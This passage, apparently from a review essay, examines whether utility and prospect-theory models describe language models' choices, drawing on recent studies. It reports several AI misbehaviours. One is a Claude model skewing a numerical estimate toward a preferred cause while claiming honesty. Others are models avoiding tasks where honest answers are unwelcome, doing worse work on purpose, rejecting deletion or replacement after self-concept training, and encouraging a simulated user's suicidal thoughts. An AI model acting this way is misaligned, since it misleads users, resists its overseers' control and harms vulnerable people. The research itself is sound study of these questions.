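Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. In one example, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is cast as Peter and has to say which of two women he likes. The general answer is a belief about people, so it doesn't commit the model to a particular choice as Peter. Similarly, someone who would sacrifice one life to save five may refuse to sacrifice two.

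Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also object that the scenarios are hypothetical, so the model never faces a consequence of its choice. The deviations that Gu and colleagues found show that one answer can be a poor predictor of another, but they provide little evidence about whether answers predict actions.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares answers with behaviour more directly. Its 300 questionnaire items cover chatbot habits such as flattering users, refusing too much and adding unrequested detail. The models' self-descriptions were consistent, but they matched behaviour on only one trait, verbosity.

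### Where preferences do affect behaviour

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues had each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose. Models could choose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting 10 or 20 items. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, like alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. When choosing between questions from Quora, models avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

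Unlike the choices in *Utility Engineering*, these choices determine what the model does next. But the model is still choosing between two options, and the study doesn't show that it would work harder to avoid a tedious task.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, did find a link between stated motivation and the quality of work. Five older models rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, and correlated at 0.33 with the quality of its work as judged by a language model. In a reply to comments on the post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman suggests that such a rating may just be a forecast of how well the model will do. His experiment with Zhou, which the post describes, avoids this problem because it varies only the prize and keeps the task the same.

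Nahum and colleagues also changed the incentives for a given task. Models were more likely to choose a task that came with a promised $1,000 reward, but encouraging prompts did not consistently improve their work. Telling them that the task was meaningless or futile made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that harmful prizes lowered quality but attractive ones did not raise it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that preferences can influence other tasks. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version of the prompt swapped the causes. Although the user wanted the most accurate estimate, most models shifted their estimates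 towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while repeatedly insisting that it was being honest.

Another of their tests measured preferences separately. Models rated leisure activities and then, in a fresh context, were asked to pick at random between two activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, a kind of effect that Zhou and Ackerman did not find.

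Preferences fitted to a model's answers to questions can also predict some parts of its behaviour better than others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such preferences to predict choices in the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

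### Why didn't better prizes help?

The rankings may show only how models answer questions about their preferences. If so, they should predict answers to similar questions, such as the one about donations, but not the quality of an essay. A larger gap in utility between the prizes shouldn't affect essay quality either, and Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend. The judges did favour essays written for the better prize at the largest gaps, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to worse writing for policies the models ranked low. The leisure experiment counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis that the rankings are only answers, because a request for a random pick isn't a question about preferences. The results fit a weaker version, in which a model is more likely to name some options, whatever the question, because training has linked them with approval.

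A commenter on the post suggested that the models could detect that the competition was fake. If they ignored the prize for that reason, harmful prizes should have had no effect, but they lowered quality under the same framing. Ackerman adds that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The harmful-prize control shows that the models registered the prize, but not that they treated it as real, since a mention of bioweapons could make a model cautious even if it treated the competition as fiction.

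Writing quality might also be the wrong place to look for an effect of preferences. The appeal to try harder rules out the simplest form of this objection, because it changed the texts in ways the judges could see. Of 59 measured features of the texts, such as length and depth of argument, 88% moved in the direction the judges favoured after the appeal, compared with 52.5% when the prize was better. Preferences might still affect which answer a model gives without affecting how well it writes. A model can help a good cause by changing one number in its estimate of giraffe spots, whereas winning an essay competition takes more than changing one word. If this is right, the same prizes should affect which of two competitions a model chooses to enter.

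The appeal improved the models' writing, which rules out the last possibility, that they were already doing their best. But a similar appeal did not improve results on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. We therefore learn little from a null result for prizes on those tests, and the same may be true of the accuracy tests by Slama and colleagues.

Even an agent that cares about the prizes need not work harder for a better one. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. An expected-utility maximiser makes the effort if

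0.2 × [u(prize) − u(no prize)] > cost of the effort.

If effort lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, a prize worth 10 more than nothing justifies the effort, but a prize worth 1 more does not. If effort doesn't lower its utility, the agent does its best for both prizes and does badly on purpose when the prize is worse than nothing. Zhou and Ackerman found roughly this pattern. But such an agent would already have written its best text before anyone appealed to it. The explanation works only if the appeal changed what the model thought the user wanted, for example a longer incident report, and not how hard it tried.

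An experimenter could make the trade-off explicit by attaching the better prize to a longer, more tedious task. A model that usually chooses to sort 80 items rather than 160, but accepts the longer list to save more pandas, would be giving something up for an outcome it ranks highly. If it never accepted the longer list, that would be much stronger evidence that the ranking doesn't motivate it.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for dangers that depend on a model working harder for outcomes it prefers. It is less reassuring for advice and estimates, because a model's preferences can make these misleading without any extra effort from the model.

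## Where do models built for people stop applying?

Expected utility, prospect theory and Epstein–Zin preferences all assume some facts about the chooser. A person owns things, spends money, grows old, and is still the same person when a gamble pays out. Economists rarely need to mention these facts, but the models' parameters depend on them for their meaning.

### Money that the model never receives

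An extra dollar may be worth less to a richer person, but a language model offered $100 receives nothing and could not spend the money. Goli and Singh (2023) faced this problem in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* and told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assume that they were survey participants paid in tokens. Because a model could reply that it had no preferences, the researchers wrote a reply in which the model agreed to take part, and placed that reply before every question. The choices they collected are therefore those of an imaginary survey participant.

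A model has no wealth, so the estimate of its γ depends on how much wealth the researcher assumes. Suppose a model is indifferent between $90 and an even chance of $50 or $150. Its γ is about 0.74 if it is assumed to have no other money, about 9 with savings of $1,000, and over 400 with $50,000. An economist can ask a person about their savings, but for a model the researcher has to choose a figure. A researcher who fits the curve to the prizes alone is assuming savings of zero.

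The money may go to someone else. Buchanan and Foster describe the model as acting for a principal, a person who delegates a decision and cannot say in advance what she would want in every case. On this reading, the fitted risk aversion is a default for cases her instructions don't cover, and we can judge it by her circumstances. If she has $50,000 in the bank, a model that gives up $10 to avoid this gamble is far too cautious for her.

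### A lifetime to discount over

People may prefer money sooner because they are impatient, expect to be richer later, or might die before a later payment arrives. For someone who cares only about their own consumption, a 2% chance of dying within a year is enough to keep the discount factor β at or below 0.98. An AI model that chooses between $100 now and $120 in a year doesn't wait for either payment, though its answer may draw on what it has learned about interest rates or impatient people.

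Goli and Singh found that both GPT models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special tense, than in languages such as English. Earlier research had reported the same pattern in people, but it compared speakers of different languages. In Goli and Singh's study, each model's discount rate changed with the language of the prompt, even though its weights stayed the same.

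It is also unclear what would count as the end of a model's life. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights, a single running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Each copy was trained on 1,200 short dialogues, which contained no wishes or value judgements.

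The training nevertheless changed what the models objected to. Copies trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Copies trained to identify with a running process rejected ending that process 52 points more often, but copies trained to identify with a goal rejected replacing that goal only 8 points more often. The copies that identified with their weights approved of being replaced by an identical deployment 74% of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18% of the time.

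These differences matter for β. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of replacing a model's weights with new ones that serve the same goal. An agent that identified with its weights, and cared only about what happened while they existed, would multiply its β by 0.9, while one that identified with its goal would leave β unchanged. Hao and Ho asked only hypothetical multiple-choice questions, so their models might not act on these answers. If they do, 1,200 sentences about what "I" means could change a model's effective lifespan, which they couldn't do for a person.

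### Losses measured from what?

A person's reference point is usually what they own or expected to own. A model owns nothing before the prompt arrives, so its reference point has to come from the text. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices between a safe and a risky option when the wording described gains or losses. It also varied how many cards with further information the models could see. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the safe option under the loss wording.

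| Model | No cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts. With four cards, the effect almost disappeared in GPT-4.1 but was slightly larger than without cards in GPT-4o-mini. Prospect-theory parameters fitted to GPT-4.1's answers without cards would therefore predict its better-informed answers badly.

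Whether an AI system appears to have a reference point can also depend on whether we measure its choices or its probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities along with its choice. Changing the wording from gains to losses lowered its rate of safe choices only from 100% to 97%, whereas in the original experiment on people the rate fell from 72% to 22%. In an edited version of the task, all 1,000 responses were safe. But the wording strongly affected the probabilities Jev returned. Its choices alone would therefore suggest that it had almost no reference point, even though its probabilities suggest that it had one.

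An AI agent may come closest to owning something when it tracks a balance during a long task, such as a $500 budget for buying supplies. An experimenter could offer the agent the same gamble after it has gained $100 and after it has lost $100, keeping the possible final balances the same in both cases. If the agent's choices differed, they would depend on the budget's history, which is closer to what prospect theory describes than a reaction to the word "lose" is.

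### Which entity is choosing?

To fit a utility function, researchers pool many answers and treat them as the choices of one agent. This is reasonable when one person gives all the answers. With a language model, at least four things could be the agent:

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Why one utility function may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until someone deletes every copy | They can produce many characters with different preferences |
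| One conversation | Until the conversation ends | The character may change partway through |
| The trained assistant character | Across conversations with the same model | Training fixes it only loosely |
| A character set by a prompt | As long as the model follows the prompt | It may fit well, but says little about other characters |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the philosophical arguments about these candidates. One objection to the weights is that their behaviour varies too much between contexts for a single set of beliefs and desires to predict it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because several data centres may handle parts of one conversation, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

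Of the earlier proposals, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the model as it runs in a single conversation, mainly because the network carries information from word to word that the written text doesn't contain. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" inside the network before the line began. A different model taking over halfway through would have had the same text but might have produced a different ending. The philosopher David Chalmers takes the related view that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, according to Lehigh University's abstract of his lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

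If each conversation is a separate agent, most of the experiments need a different interpretation. Researchers usually start a new conversation for every question, so 50 repetitions of a question would give one choice from each of 50 agents. The choice sensitivity κ would then measure how much the agents differ, not how noisily one of them chooses. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) treats each session as a separate participant.

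Another view is that preferences belong to the character a chatbot plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his co-authors argued that a chatbot has no preferences of its own but can play a character that appears to have them. In their words, "it is role-play all the way down". They added that the distinction matters less once a chatbot can affect the world, for example by sending email, because an email sent in character still has real effects.

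*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network first learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain why Claude writes about "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings, and why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure whether the network also has aims outside the character.

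Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such aims in Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, both as the ordinary assistant and as characters set by prompts, and fitted utilities to each one's choices. An "evil" character's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

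Yet the characters shared some internal mechanisms. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that predicted the assistant's preferences. They then added this pattern to the model's activity on the description of one task and subtracted it on the description of the other. The probability of choosing the first task rose to about 95%, averaged over six other characters, and was about 5% when the signs were reversed. The researchers found no clear sign of a further set of preferences common to all the characters. If that is right, a utility function fitted to the assistant's choices describes the assistant, and no single utility function describes the model's weights.

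The assistant character isn't fully stable either. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely three open models kept to that character over the course of a conversation. The models stayed in character for coding and how-to questions but drifted in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings, and one Llama model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A γ measured with short questions about money may therefore not apply late in a conversation that causes drift.

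Pooling answers from different characters can also make them look like the answers of a single agent who resembles none of them. Suppose half the answers come from a character with a γ of 5 and half from a risk-neutral one. The first values an even chance of $50 or $150 at $59, and the second values it at $100. When the alternative is a sure $80, the first always takes the $80 and the second always gambles. The combined answers look like those of one very noisy agent with a γ of about 1.5, although neither character is noisy or has that γ.

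### Preference, prediction or arithmetic?

Even if we know which character is answering, we may not know what question it is answering. Suppose we ask a model for the smallest sure amount it would take instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. The model could report its own preference, predict what a person would say, or calculate the expected value. If its utility for money is √x, it would report a preference of $25. Someone with the median prospect-theory parameters from 1992 would accept about $37, and the expected value is $50.

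Two changes to the prompt would help tell these readings apart. One is to add that people in the relevant group usually take $20 over this gamble. The other is to say that the money will pay a $40 bill and that anything left over goes back. The certainty equivalents would be:

| Prompt | Own preference | Prediction of a person | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | $25 | $37 | $50 |
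| People usually take $20 instead | $25 | $20 or less | $50 |
| Only the first $40 is useful | $10 | $15 | $50 |

The information about other people affects only the prediction, but the bill also affects the preference, because a sure $40 now does everything that $100 could do. A model that averages the stated amounts would still turn down $40, or even $49. A more careful calculation would count only the useful dollars and give $20.

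A third change is to vary who chooses. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) did this with a story about commenting on a friend's cake, asking the model what a named character would say, what the user should say, or what it would say itself. For the gamble, we could ask "What would Ana take?", "What should I take?" and "What would you take?" If the model answers $37 for Ana and $50 for the other two questions, it can predict human caution without sharing it. Identical answers would leave the question open, as GPT-5.6's did in the token gamble.

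Some researchers explicitly ask models to predict human choices. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education and income, and asked them to predict that person's choices between lotteries. The researchers then fitted a constant relative risk aversion utility function to the predictions. Studies of a model's own preferences use the same formula, but here its parameter γ is an estimate of the participant's risk aversion.

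A model may also imitate people without being asked to. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a country with two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In one condition, people there preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests that they favoured Tenits. The models favoured Tenits too, though less strongly when doing so meant giving up more expected value. In another condition, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is what anyone who valued the currencies equally would do. The models still favoured Tenits, so they seem to have copied the choice without working out what it implied about people's preferences.

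In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion in people, which gave an average λ of 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07, and then accepted or rejected bets. The higher the λ in the summary, the more loss aversion the models showed. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may simply have been following it. Their currency experiments don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of imitation. Both models are now old, and newer ones may copy less.

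Expected value explains the choices of some newer models well. In Marks and Vollberg's main experiment, when the options differed in expected value, GPT-5 nano took the better gamble 99.9% of the time and the worse one 0.2%. Kimi K2.5 usually followed expected value too, but when it could see its earlier ratings of how the outcomes would feel, it took the better gamble only 74% of the time and the worse one 26%. So a model can calculate in one context and do something else in another, even when the gambles are the same.

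Human-looking choices are weak evidence that a model is imitating people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) trained a very small language model only on calculations of expected value. The model had never read anything written by a person, but its internal representations helped predict people's choices better than many established behavioural models do. The researchers fitted the representations to human data in a separate step, so the small model didn't choose as people do. Still, the result shows that learning arithmetic can produce some of the structure in human choices.

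The hardest interpretation to confirm is that the model has a preference of its own. Even if its certainty equivalent stayed at $25 regardless of what people usually do, and fell when extra money was useless, the model might only be answering out of habit. Better evidence would be behaviour outside the question, such as writing better for prizes it ranked highly, but models tested this way wrote no better.

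### The argument from firms

An economist could accept all of this and still fit utility functions to language models. Firms and governments have no feelings either, yet economists describe a firm as maximising profit, and a central bank as minimising a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between inflation and its target. The bank's committee members disagree and eventually retire, but the formula is useful as long as it predicts the interest rates they set. Like Dennett's intentional stance, this approach requires only good predictions.

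It even offers a way to decide which entity is the agent. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who look for entities whose behaviour we can predict well from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. By this standard, if one utility function fits a model's choices in every conversation about household budgets, we can treat those conversations as a single agent.

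Using these theories only to describe choices is a good answer to the complaint that language models don't feel losses or enjoy money, but it means giving up any conclusion about feelings. A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 would not show that losses feel bad to a language model, just as a squared penalty on inflation in a central bank's objective does not show that inflation feels bad to the bank.

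The comparison is also weaker because a firm has features that help keep its fitted parameters stable. Its balance sheet shows its wealth, its accounting rules define a loss, and its contracts and policies carry over from year to year even when the staff change. A language model has none of these by default, so whoever fits the function has to check that something else keeps the parameters stable.

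These theories can describe an AI system's choices only while the context stays fixed, including the version of the model, the character it plays, the person it chooses for and the way the options appear. In Buchanan and Foster's study, layout alone changed one Llama model's estimated risk aversion by a factor of about 60. A company that uses one model with one set of instructions to approve refunds can keep the context fixed fairly easily, at least until it updates the model.

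A fitted model also has to predict choices that weren't used to fit it, and do so better than simpler rules. For GPT-5 nano, the rule "take the higher expected value" has no parameters and almost always predicts the choice correctly unless the options tie, so estimating γ or λ adds little. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory even roughly matched Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's preferences among gambles with three outcomes. However, the prospect-theory prediction used fixed parameter values close to those for people. The result shows that this version of the theory doesn't describe Gemma, but other values might have fit better.

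Finally, the parameters have to predict choices in new tasks without refitting. Suppose a model values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $37. A power utility function with a γ of about 0.3 fits this answer, and so does prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters. For a 10% chance of $100, the power function predicts a certainty equivalent of just under $4, while prospect theory predicts about $15. If the model's answer is $10, it is probably calculating the expected value, and neither set of parameters predicts the new choice.

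A parameter that fails only this last test can still be useful within its original task. For example, if a firm demands a 12% return before it builds a factory, knowing this helps predict which factories it will build, but not how much it will pay to insure them.
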